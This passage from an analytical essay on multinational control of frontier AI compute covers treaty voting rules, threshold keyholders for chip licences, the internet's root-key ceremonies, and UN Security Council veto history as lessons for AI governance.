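If countries own all the equity, the United States can't pass major decisions alone because it needs another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough. If one of them disagreed, the others would probably need votes from outside the founding group.

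The result changes if companies buy some of the 23%, because their shares carry no votes. The table assumes that the project counts only voting shares, and that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Buyers of the 23% | US share of votes | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 7.9 points |
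| Companies buy all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | None |

Since the project would sell the 23% in stages, it would begin in the situation shown in the last row. The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes, and only the second condition, which would require it to persuade five other founders, would prevent it from taking major decisions alone.

But MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out that second condition, so the United States could start out able to deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions. Intelsat's rule avoided the problem by requiring 12.5% in addition to the American votes, however many the United States had, and a new treaty could do the same.

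The division between ordinary and major decisions matters as much as the percentages. The draft's list of major decisions includes choosing the AI company, deploying a model and setting limits on the model's values, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person. Starting a training run isn't on the list, although a general safety policy for development needs two-thirds of the votes. A member can also use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model outside the project if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to check that the model can't meaningfully automate AI research. That approval isn't on the list either, so the United States could apparently approve its own request.

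Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, and the draft doesn't stop an accused member from voting, so the United States could use its 52% to veto a penalty against itself.

Even perfect voting rules would not give the partners control of the machines, so MacAskill adds divided decryption keys and kill switches. The partners could also threaten to withhold supplies. For example, the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for equipment to make advanced chips, which the Netherlands could threaten to cut off. This dependence resembles the need for foreign ground stations in Intelsat's time, but a cutoff would limit the supply of future chips, not the use of those already running. As Forethought notes, the dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI.

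### Three other consortium proposals

The most restrictive proposal would allow only one advanced AI developer in the world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call for a single, highly secure facility, isolated from the internet, and a global moratorium on training runs elsewhere above a limit, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. They give Singapore as an example of a neutral location for the facility. All members would share the benefits, but only a carefully selected group of researchers would do the most sensitive work.

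They set out no voting rule and explicitly leave political feasibility aside. This is a serious gap, because a single developer gives enormous power to whoever can direct it. A small host like Singapore might be less tempted than the United States to seek world power, but somebody would still need to restrain the facility's managers. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would allow more varied research but make security and control harder.

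*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership to reduce other countries' dependence on the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have talent and computing power but can't keep up with the frontier alone. The memo estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It projects that the chips and other hardware for a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, which countries could afford more easily together.

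They also argue that the partnership could recruit enough talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes researchers born elsewhere who now work for American companies, and many may not want to leave.

The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than its member countries, and its members would share costs and licences. The memo leaves the voting rules to the founders. The plan might give members joint control over their own models, but it wouldn't restrain American or Chinese developers, and it would add another project that could act without the rest of the world's consent. It also has the host problem on a smaller scale. The plan relies on five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each, so each would be at least as large as the cluster in the running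 example.

Bostrom's open global investment model relies on company law instead of a new international organization. One or more AGI companies, probably American, would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rival powers. He suggests a possible limit of, say, 20% for any one country. Wide ownership would spread the profits and give influential people in many countries a financial reason to oppose a government takeover.

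However, shares can carry unequal votes. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a founder held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founder would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes to be widely distributed too, but his model doesn't guarantee it. Ordinary shareholders also often leave voting to fund managers. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

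The host government would keep its power to regulate the company, block products and halt development, but would promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom proposes to strengthen this promise with treaties, assets in other countries and a cryptographic lock. A group of countries would periodically send signed messages to the American data centres, which would stop if too few arrived. In his example, any two-thirds of the countries could halt the data centres by withholding their messages. With nine countries, six would have to do so, and messages from four would keep the data centres running.

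That lock is meant to protect investors if a government seizes the company, but it wouldn't require the company to get permission before starting a run. While the company and its host government remained independent, each could obstruct the other, an advantage over a nationalized project. Unless the lock worked, the foreign shareholders would add much less restraint, because the company could operate without their cooperation, as France did with Eurodif.

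### Slowness, spies and monopoly

Countries take time to set up a joint project and to make decisions within it. Intelsat was unusually quick, but two years passed between the American law that launched it and the first international agreements, and the permanent agreements took another four years to negotiate. Even in the four months Urenco allows for considering a new research programme, the cluster in the running example could finish four 29-day training runs.

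Bostrom argues that ordinary companies have an advantage here because investors already understand their rules and nobody has to wait for a treaty. Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid paralysis by letting the partnership's appointed leaders make operational decisions themselves. That would speed up routine work, but it could let those leaders start a dangerous run before the member governments had discussed it. A sensible compromise is to let the leaders approve small experiments and require a vote only for frontier-scale workloads, although the owners would then need a reliable way to enforce the threshold.

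More partners also mean more people who could steal the model. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may make their project less secure, and suggest that most members join the moratorium without taking part in the research. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large programme can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined that project with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. MacAskill's choice of founding countries reduces this risk somewhat, since five of the nine already share intelligence. Secrecy between partners would also make it harder to check the model for secret loyalties.

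The most serious objection is that a successful joint project could itself concentrate too much power. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months could be very valuable. But he lists concentration and abuse of power among the project's disadvantages compared with regulated private companies, and says this is one of his main hesitations.

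If the members agree to stop frontier training elsewhere, the joint project becomes a monopoly and its internal safeguards matter much more. If the United States then took over the project, there might be no independent developer of similar strength left to compete with it. A government that seized one of several separate companies would still face the others, although it might be able to seize all those on its own territory. Giving up that protection for a pause seems worthwhile only if the partners can stop the operator as well as outvote it.

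## Who should hold the keys

Partners can stop an operator only if their keyholders can refuse it. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster now has nine keyholders, and any five can approve its work. Who the nine are determines whether this rule restrains anyone.

A good keyholder must be independent of the operator and the other keyholders. It must be able to judge requests, using its own staff or experts it has chosen. The law has to protect it from punishment for refusing. It must answer to somebody who can remove it for corruption or carelessness. It must also act on time, which for weekly licences means every week, including holidays.

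A keyholder's accountability conflicts with its independence, because anyone who can remove a keyholder can also pressure it. Fixed terms would help, as would barring the body that appoints a keyholder from dismissing it.

### When nine keyholders count as one

Two keyholders are independent if no single person, company or government can get both their signatures by ordering, paying or threatening them, or by taking their keys. Designers can test an m-of-n rule, which requires m of the n keyholders to sign, by listing the keyholders whose signatures each powerful actor could get in these ways. If an actor's list has at least m names, that actor can approve a run alone. An actor that can prevent n − m + 1 keyholders from signing can block every run alone. For example, a government that can command all nine keyholders in a group of nine can approve or block any run, however different the nine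 organizations look.

Suppose a regulator, an auditor, a chipmaker, a university and a civil-rights group in the host state each hold one of nine keys. Two bodies in a second country and two in a third hold the rest. If an emergency law lets the host government order the five keyholders in its country to sign, it has enough signatures without any from abroad.

Splitting the keys protects much less if one government commands most of them. Suppose a run needs approval from five of nine keyholders. If each independently had a 10% chance of approving a dangerous run, it would go ahead about 0.09% of the time. If the host government commands five keys and has a 10% chance of wanting the run, the chance is at least 10%, over a hundred times higher. Giving one country several representatives doesn't solve this. In their 2025 report on international uses of flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie expect that states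 would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

A structured rule specifies who must sign as well as how many. The chips could require five signatures, with at least one from each of the three countries. The host government would then have to persuade at least one keyholder in each of the other two. Buterin's demand for a signatory with no military ties is a rule of this kind.

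The drawback is that more parties can block a run. Under the plain rule, blocking one took five refusals. Now the two keyholders in either smaller country can do it together, so a government that controls both has a veto. The host government already had one, since the other countries hold only four keys between them. If each government controls its own keyholders, the nine keys amount to a 3-of-3 rule, in which all three governments must approve a run.

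The structured rule also makes accidental stoppages more common. Suppose each keyholder is unreachable in 5% of weeks, independently of the others. Under the plain rule, too few would be available in about one week in 30,000. Under the structured rule, one of the smaller countries would have nobody available in about one week in 200, or once every four years. Adding a third keyholder in each of those countries would reduce this to one week in 4,000 without giving the host government any more power. Requiring signatures from only two countries would remove the smaller countries' vetoes, but the host government would then need just one ally.

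### Which bodies could qualify

No type of organization meets all the requirements.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Expert staff, secure buildings and some ability to resist other governments | May want to misuse AI themselves |
| Developers other than the operator | Understand best what a run could produce | Gain from blocking a competitor or learning its plans |
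| Chip makers | Know the hardware | Sell more chips when more runs go ahead, and already sign the firmware |
| Courts | Judges are hard to dismiss and give reasons | Little technical knowledge, and one state's law binds them |
| Auditors | Can examine a run in detail | Depend on whoever pays them |
| International bodies | Answer to several governments, and treaties can protect their staff | Often slow, and rely on member states for money |
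| Civil-society organizations | Usually gain nothing from a run | Weak legal protection, and may answer only to donors |
| Randomly chosen citizens | Nobody can bribe them before the draw | Need time to learn, and are exposed to pressure afterwards |

The operator shouldn't hold a key. It has already approved the run by asking for permission, so if any five of nine keyholders can authorize a run, giving the operator a key would reduce the number of outside approvals it needs from five to four.

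Governments in several blocs seem unavoidable as keyholders, because a private keyholder can't resist its own state for long. Private keyholders are still useful because a government would find it harder to hide an order sent to five separate organizations. Auditors may be more useful as advisers than as keyholders, provided the firm doesn't choose or pay them.

Judges can approve search warrants at short notice, so a judge on duty could check that a request followed the rules without having to assess the science. A panel of citizens would be better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to change the rules or dismiss a keyholder.

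### The internet's root key

Separate people already share control of a key that protects the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. Computers can check signatures on the addresses they receive, and all of those signatures ultimately depend on this one root key. The IANA department of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, manages the key. ICANN's *Inside the Room* warns that if computers could no longer trust the signatures, attackers could redirect users to malicious sites without their realizing.

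The key is in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module. Another seven people hold shares of a key that decrypts the backups, and any five can recover it. They must all come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, to the affiliate that runs IANA, or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the address system.

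Each officer carries a key to a deposit box at the site, not a share of the root key. The box contains a smart card that helps to activate the module. The policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the protection comes from the boxes, the witnesses and the cameras.

Anyone can apply to become a "trusted community representative", the general name for officers and share holders. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they are unpaid but can get help with travel costs. IANA looks for people with integrity, sound judgment and an understanding of the system, and seeks a wide spread of countries and cultures across the group. It then checks candidates' backgrounds and publishes the names and countries of those it appoints. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries, only one of whom is from the United States,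 and 12 people in reserve.

The officers meet about four times a year, alternating between the sites, for a ceremony that produces three months of signatures. At least three must attend, and IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says IANA invites more in case of travel problems. IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the script and software. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* records that the August 2026 ceremony was completed.

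IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says to expect an emergency ceremony within about 48 to 72 hours of the announcement. That would be quick enough for approving an AI training run but slow for stopping one, since the cluster in the running example would do about 10²⁵ operations in 72 hours.

The main weakness of this precedent is that ICANN chooses the people who check its work and can dismiss an officer who goes a year without attending a ceremony. An AI company shouldn't have these powers over its keyholders.

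### What went wrong in 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in California, a safe would not open even though its lock had accepted the combination. Davies (2020) recounts in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into it, and the ceremony took place four days late. Davies, who ran IANA, worried that the officers might have to fly home before the work was finished.

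The pandemic then made it hard for officers to travel to the April ceremony. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area. ICANN moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, and everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three so nobody would have to meet again that year.

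ICANN's staff had four credentials and needed only three, so the seven holders counted as one under the definition of independence above. The staff also kept the extra signatures and released them three months at a time, much as an AI company might save up operating licences.

This was probably the right decision for the internet, because an outage would have hurt many people and anyone could watch the ceremony. But an AI operator with the same emergency powers would have a reason to invent emergencies. Davies calls the worldwide dispersal of keyholders "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat like the pandemic. An AI scheme would therefore need substitute keyholders already in place and independent of the operator.

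The current emergency rules still let ICANN act without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, staff can create a temporary key elsewhere. Both sites, and the smart cards inside them, are in the United States, so the American government could seize everything it needed regardless of the officers' nationalities.

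These weaknesses matter less for the root key than they would for AI. Davies says the system is designed mainly against undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it finds out that someone has broken in. Replacing a key doesn't undo a training run or recover stolen weights. (Even for the internet, a planned replacement is slow: ICANN first published the newest root key in January 2025 and planned to start using it in October 2026.)

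AI keyholders would also do different work from crypto officers, who check that the staff follow a script. They would have to decide whether a training run was safe, and might have to refuse a powerful company. But an AI scheme could be stricter about missing approvals. It doesn't need an emergency rule that lets training start without the keyholders, because a run that starts four days late costs its developer money, while expired root signatures could disrupt the internet.

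### What keyholders may see

The root-key ceremonies can be public because little besides the key material has to stay secret. But an AI company would have to protect its code, data and methods. Keyholders can't judge a run without seeing some of these, but full access would give them secrets that could help a rival company or government.

Under scoped disclosure, each keyholder sees only what its decision requires. All nine might see the number of chips, the planned number of operations and the stated purpose of the run. An auditor could also read the code and test earlier versions of the model, then give the others a signed summary. The others would depend on the auditor, so the firm might get five approvals by deceiving only the auditor. Each bloc should therefore have its own auditor, though every extra auditor could leak secrets.

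Zero-knowledge proofs let keyholders check some claims about secret material without reading it. Suppose a developer has published 2⁵ = 32 and wants to prove that it knows the exponent, 5, without revealing it. It picks a random number, say 3, and sends a keyholder 2³ = 8. The keyholder replies with a random challenge, say 2. The developer answers 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, and the keyholder confirms that 2¹³ and 8 × 32² both equal 8,192.

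The answer 13 doesn't reveal the 5 because the keyholder doesn't know the 3. Someone who didn't know the 5 could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Working back from 32 to 5 is easy, but nobody can do this with numbers of realistic size. A Schnorr signature uses the same formula.

More elaborate proofs could show that the operation counts of 100,000 chips add up to less than 10²⁶ without revealing any chip's count. But these proofs can't show that the counts are true, so the chips would have to sign them. Proving that a whole training run followed its declared plan is much harder, because producing the proof takes far more computation than the run itself.

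The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests that chips themselves might also verify that a run did not use certain types of data or training methods, without exposing private information. Keyholders could then learn the result and little else. Aarne and Petrie add that chip owners would always know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse an illegal demand.

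As Aarne and Petrie point out, misuse often depends on what people do with a computation's results. A run that trains a loyal assistant for a hospital may look much like one that trains a loyal assistant for a dictator. Keyholders therefore can't rely on cryptographic proofs alone and would also need to question the firm's staff and read its contracts.

### Lost keys and captured keyholders

Keyholders have to notice losses before too many accumulate. IANA requires the seven people who hold backup shares to prove every year that they still have them, and tests or updates their cards every five years. Its policy sets different recovery procedures for the loss of two to four shares and the loss of five or more. That threshold makes sense because anyone who found five shares could recover the key that decrypts the backups.

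The holders of a threshold key can replace a member without changing the chips. Suppose that keyholders 1 and 3 in the earlier toy example, where the shares of the secret 5 were 8, 11 and 14, want to expel keyholder 2. They choose a random line through the origin, such as 2x, and add its values to their shares. Keyholder 1's share becomes 8 + 2 = 10, and keyholder 3's becomes 14 + 6 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. The secret is still 5 because the added line is zero at x = 0. Keyholder 2's old share no longer recovers the secret when combined with keyholder 1's new one, because the result is 2 × 10 − 11 = 9. A successor can receive a share on the same line as the new shares.

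This works only if the remaining keyholders destroy their old shares. With separate keys, the chips would instead need a firmware update to remove the expelled keyholder's public key.

Deciding who may expel a keyholder is harder. If every keyholder has to agree to an expulsion, a captured one can veto its own removal. If five of nine can expel the others, they can replace them with allies and take permanent control. A reasonable compromise would be to require votes from seven of the other eight, including at least one from each bloc, and let the expelled member's bloc choose the successor. This would still fail if a government had captured three keyholders, or both keyholders in a bloc that had only two, because they could block each other's removal.

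Staggered terms slow a gradual takeover. IANA can retire officers after five years but replaces at most one long-serving officer at each regular ceremony. If an AI scheme replaced one of its nine keyholders every three months, a government that controlled every appointment would need 15 months to install five of its own. IANA sets no term limit for the holders of backup shares, three of whom have served since 2010. Long service preserves experience but gives an attacker more time to find and influence the holders.

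### Limits on the keyholders

Keyholders could abuse their power by shutting down a rival's chips or writing rules that favoured their own companies. As a safeguard, Aarne and Petrie would require every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign each rule change. Smaller states could share one seat. But the approver most willing to take risks could then veto a safety rule that all the others wanted, and this would be more likely in a larger group.

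Each set of rules would expire, for example after three months, so that owners had to install the next one. If the approvers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single approver could use the deadline to extract concessions. But a majority that had agreed to stricter rules could also secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several defences against this. The approvers could raise the number of signatures an extension needs, or have chips attest to the rules they are running. They could also keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. But a high threshold for extensions makes it easier for a few approvers to extract concessions from everyone else by withholding their signatures, and the numbering devices need further research.

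They also propose a minimum set of permitted uses that no approver could take away. Small clusters with slow outside connections could always run anything, and models that the authorities had once approved as safe could remain available forever. They compare this to a bill of rights but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Permanent approval would be a mistake if a model later turned out to be dangerous.

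They also suggest that chips could accept an operating licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of those states to agree. This protects chip owners but weakens joint control. With nine states, it is a 1-of-9 rule, and any one of them could approve a frontier run by its own military. Requiring all nine signatures would prevent this but would let any one state shut the chips down. A 5-of-9 rule protects equally against both abuses, since it takes five keyholders to start a run and five to block it.

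## When keyholders refuse: the veto problem

Any rule that prevents a few keyholders from starting a run also lets a few keyholders block one. If any m of n keyholders can authorize a run, any n − m + 1 can block it by refusing, so the two numbers add up to n + 1. Requiring one more signature to guard against dangerous runs therefore reduces by one the number of refusals needed to block a harmless run.

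### Capture and blockage

Suppose five keyholders control the 100,000-chip cluster and act independently. Each has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that someone who wants a dangerous run can get its signature. Each also has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless run.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a dangerous run needs at least three captured keyholders. There are ten possible groups of exactly three, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%, so the chance of exactly three captures is 0.81%. The chance of four or five captures adds 0.046%, for a total of 0.86%. Blocking a harmless run also takes three keyholders, so it has the same 0.86% chance.

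The last two columns of the table allow for dependence between keyholders. They include a 1% chance of an event that captures all five at once, and a separate 1% chance of an event that makes all five refuse. Each keyholder's overall chance is still 10%.

| Rule | Capture, if independent | Blockage, if independent | Capture, with a common cause | Blockage, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
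| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% | 1.0% | 39% |

If the keyholders are independent, requiring five signatures instead of three makes capture more than 800 times less likely. With the common cause, the same change reduces the chance of capture by less than half and makes blockage over 20 times as likely. Requiring extra signatures is therefore a poor trade-off unless the keyholders are independent.

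Blockages also add up when each licence lasts only a short time. If refusals in different weeks are unrelated, weekly licences would leave the cluster idle for about four weeks a year under the 4-of-5 rule and 21 weeks under the 5-of-5 rule.

Adding independent keyholders can reduce the chances of both blockage and capture, but finding enough of them is difficult. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the chance of blockage is 0.83%, about the same as under a 3-of-5 rule, while the chance of capture falls to 0.006%.

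### How much power a veto gives

Sastry and colleagues warn that multiparty control could "concentrate enormous power" in the hands of every party with a veto. They add that well-meant rules giving many groups a veto have blocked desirable progress before, including progress towards the rules' own goals.

The warning assumes that one refusal is enough to block an action, as in their own design. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a keyholder can block an action only if two others also refuse.

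It also assumes that the operator has no other source of chips. If only this cluster has locks, a refused firm can try to rent chips elsewhere. The veto is much more powerful when the locks cover all large clusters, and most powerful under the scheme in *d/acc*, where any one of three signatories could halt the whole industry.

Finally, a veto gives a keyholder less power than outright control, because the keyholder can't make the cluster do anything. It can influence other matters only by demanding something in exchange for its consent. How much it can demand depends on how much a delay would hurt everyone else, and interrupting services that people already rely on does far more harm than postponing a new training run. Sastry and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for rules that require unanimous consent, cover most of the world's compute, and apply to existing services as well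 as new training runs.

### Permits for a parking lot

Heller (1998) asked why many Moscow storefronts stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. His explanation was that anyone who wanted to use one of the buildings needed permission from several bodies. He called this an anticommons, where a resource goes to waste because many people can each keep the others out. In a commons, such as a fishery, people overuse the resource because nobody can keep the others out.

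Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modeled this with a village parking lot. A space is worth $120 when the lot is nearly empty and a dollar less for each car that parks there. A single owner would charge $60, admit 60 cars and earn $3,600. If drivers instead need a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another, each seller charges $40, only 40 cars come, and the sellers earn $3,200 between them.

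Both would earn more by charging $30 each. But either seller could then raise its price to $45 and earn $2,025 instead of $1,800, while the other's income fell to $1,350. More sellers make this worse. With five, each charges $20, and the lot admits 20 cars, a third as many as under a single owner.

In the model, drivers must buy every permit, so it describes a 5-of-5 rule well. Under 3-of-5, the firm could ignore a keyholder who demanded money and go to the others, so three keyholders would have to hold out together. The same competition would also let a firm with a dangerous run buy signatures cheaply. Payment for approval should be illegal under any threshold.

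Joint control is meant to prevent some AI runs, whereas Buchanan and Yoon treat unused spaces as a loss. They accept that officials who issue permits may not want money and may need a reason to refuse. A keyholder might refuse because it thinks the run is dangerous, and then better evidence or a smaller run could change its mind. A keyholder holding out for payment will sign once it gets enough. A rival developer or government that wants to sabotage the run may refuse any price, like the "genuine zealot" whom Buchanan and Yoon mention. A keyholder may also be absent.

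The chips can't distinguish between these cases, because in each one a signature is missing. Keyholders could be required to publish their reasons, which would quickly reveal an absence, but a saboteur could write a plausible safety objection.

### Eighty years of vetoes

The United Nations Security Council has the best-documented record of vetoes. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution fails if any of the five votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). A permanent member that abstains doesn't block the resolution, unlike a keyholder who doesn't sign.

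According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the UN's founders limited the veto to five members because the League of Nations had given one to every member of its council and ended in gridlock. The great powers would not have joined without a veto. The United States and China might demand the same in an AI agreement.

By the end of 2025, the permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. At most 56 of these can have received more than one veto, so at least 208 were blocked by just one country each. In September 2025, for example, the United States blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported, according to TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure' akin to Rwanda*. If a veto had required two permanent members, far fewer drafts would have been blocked, although countries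 might have found allies to vote with them.

The permanent members of the UN Security Council have used the veto unevenly. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 156 vetoes by Russia and the Soviet Union and 94 by the United States. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 1990. The rate also varies with relations between the great powers. Members vetoed ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, but seven in 2024 alone. A group of AI keyholders that worked smoothly in a calm decade could similarly deadlock during a crisis.

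Many vetoes had little to do with the danger of the proposal. The Soviet Union cast 51 against countries applying to join the UN, at a time when it worried about a pro-Western majority there. Russia has told the General Assembly that vetoes rarely reflect disagreements of principle and often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council". Russia has cast the most vetoes, so it has an interest in playing them down, but its remark also suggests that some sponsors of resolutions want a veto to embarrass the country that casts it.

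The count also leaves out "pocket vetoes", which block a draft without a formal vote. AI companies would likewise avoid submitting runs they expected keyholders to reject, so a low refusal rate wouldn't show that keyholders had little power.

Vetoes are especially powerful against anything that must be renewed. In September 2026, Russia and China ended the mandate of a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran by vetoing its renewal, although 11 Security Council members voted for it, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports. On 30 October, one day before the mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara ran out, Russia vetoed a US draft on the territory that also had 11 votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). An operating licence gives keyholders the same leverage each time it comes up for renewal.

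A different default can reverse the effect of a veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended UN sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" to restore the sanctions on 27 September 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. Because the sanctions don't need renewal, they survived Russia and China's 2026 veto, which ended the panel of experts monitoring them. Russia and China, however, deny that the sanctions are in force, and the committee meant to oversee them has no chair and can't work.

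Attempts to restrain the UN Security Council veto have had limited success. The UN Charter requires a Council member to abstain when it is a party to the dispute, except in votes on sanctions or the use of force. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance from 1946 to 1951 and 16 violations from 1952 to 1990, and says compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. The General Assembly has held a debate after each veto since 2022, but in 2024 the number of vetoed drafts was the highest since 1986. The Assembly can also take up matters that deadlock the Council, but its resolutions on peace and security are only recommendations.

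Abolishing the UN Security Council veto would require the consent of all five countries that have it. Designers of an AI scheme should therefore assume that any veto they grant at the start will be permanent. Keyholders with a conflict of interest might not recuse themselves, so designers should also build conflict-of-interest rules into the locks, for instance by making the chips ignore a rival developer's key.

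### What each remedy lets back in

Designers could make it easier to continue a run than to start one. Suppose that starting takes four of the five signatures but renewing a licence takes only two. The chance of a wrongful halt at each renewal falls from 8.1% to 0.046%. But a firm could get honest keyholders to approve an innocent-looking run, change its plans, and continue with the help of two captured keyholders, and the chance that at least two are captured is 8.1%. The opposite arrangement, in which any one keyholder can stop a run, would catch such a firm but give every rival a veto.

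Longer licences give keyholders fewer chances to block a run by mistake, absence or malice, but they also let the operator, or a government that seizes the cluster, act alone for longer. Under a one-year licence, either could run more than 10²⁷ operations alone.

Approving runs by default after a deadline, say two weeks, would prevent absent keyholders from blocking them. But runs would then start unless keyholders objected, so anyone who could silence the keyholders could start one. Silencing a keyholder is easier than capturing it, since an attacker can jam its messages without stealing its key. If the chips themselves apply the deadline, the operator only has to unplug the network cable and wait. Substitute keyholders would be safer, because the chips would still wait for signatures.

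An appeal panel could overrule unreasonable refusals, but if the panel could approve a run alone, anyone who captured it would control the cluster. Suppose instead that a run needs either four of the five keyholders, or two keyholders and the panel. If the panel has the same 10% chances of capture and refusal as a keyholder, the chances of capture and blockage are both 0.86%, the same as under a plain 3-of-5 rule. The panel is therefore worthwhile only if it is more independent or better informed than the keyholders.

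Weighted votes make it harder for minor parties to hold up a run. Suppose one large state has three votes, four smaller ones have one each, and approval takes four votes. The large state needs only one ally, while the others can approve a run without it only if all four agree. But the chances of capture and blockage both rise to 3.4%, four times as high as under 3-of-5 with equal votes. The proposed American majority in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan has the same weakness.

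Emergency powers let one official act immediately, so that official, or whoever controls the office, can again use the cluster alone. Even under a 72-hour limit, the cluster would do 14.4 million hours of expert work at the blogger's rate. Ten such emergencies in a row would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Any emergency power should have a yearly limit and cover only models that the keyholders have already examined.

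### An urgent defence

Suppose hackers are using AI to break into a country's water utilities. A firm wants to use the cluster for two days to find and fix the weaknesses, but one keyholder's government supports the hackers and refuses.

If one of the five keyholders is hostile and refuses to sign, the defence can't start under a 5-of-5 rule. Under 4-of-5, all four of the others must sign. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or being absent, the defence fails 34% of the time. Under 3-of-5, only three of those four must sign, and the chance of failure falls to 5.2%. An ordinary majority rule therefore handles a single hostile keyholder fairly well without any emergency power.

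In April 2026, China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that asked countries to coordinate defensive efforts in the Strait of Hormuz, including escorts for merchant ships. Dnews' *Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, says that only Pakistan and Colombia abstained. The veto denied the plan the Council's backing but couldn't stop any navy from escorting ships. A keyholder's veto would keep chips switched off, so a wrongful one could do more harm than a wrongful veto of a resolution.

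Honest keyholders might also hesitate, because a search for weaknesses looks much the same whether the firm plans to repair or exploit them. To avoid the delay, keyholders could examine a defensive model in advance and permanently allow it to run on 5,000 chips. But this would give the firm the equivalent of 42,000 full-time workers on tasks the model can do, and the firm could use that capacity for attacks.

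### A hospital on a halted cluster

Suppose a hospital uses a model on the same cluster to read scans, and an electricity company uses another to balance its grid. The keyholders discover that the firm is training something dangerous and refuse to renew its licences. If the licences cover the whole cluster, the hospital and the electricity company also lose their models. Doctors might read the scans themselves, with delays, but a grid operator without a backup could face blackouts within minutes.

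A mistaken halt would do the same damage. Under 3-of-5 with weekly licences, the hospital could expect a wrongful interruption about once every two years. Keyholders who know this may be afraid to stop a run that really is dangerous. A hostile blocking group could threaten a shutdown to pressure the country that depends on these services.

A week's warning would give customers time to switch to something else, but the cluster could complete about a quarter of a 10²⁶ run in that week. Reducing capacity by ten percentage points a day would still let it complete about a sixth of the run.

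A better design would give essential services their own chips, with licences that any two of the five keyholders can renew. The expected time between wrongful halts would then be about 40 years. The keyholders would have to restrict these chips to approved programs. Otherwise, the firm could move its dangerous work onto them, and the keyholders could not halt that work without disrupting patients' care. No current AI chip can enforce a restriction to approved programs against its owner.

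Until one can, hospitals and grid operators should keep essential models on small clusters of their own, below the threshold for joint permission. A hospital with 100 chips could then keep reading scans whatever the keyholders decided about the other 100,000. It would still need a backup for ordinary breakdowns.

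## Whether shared control survives a state that uses force

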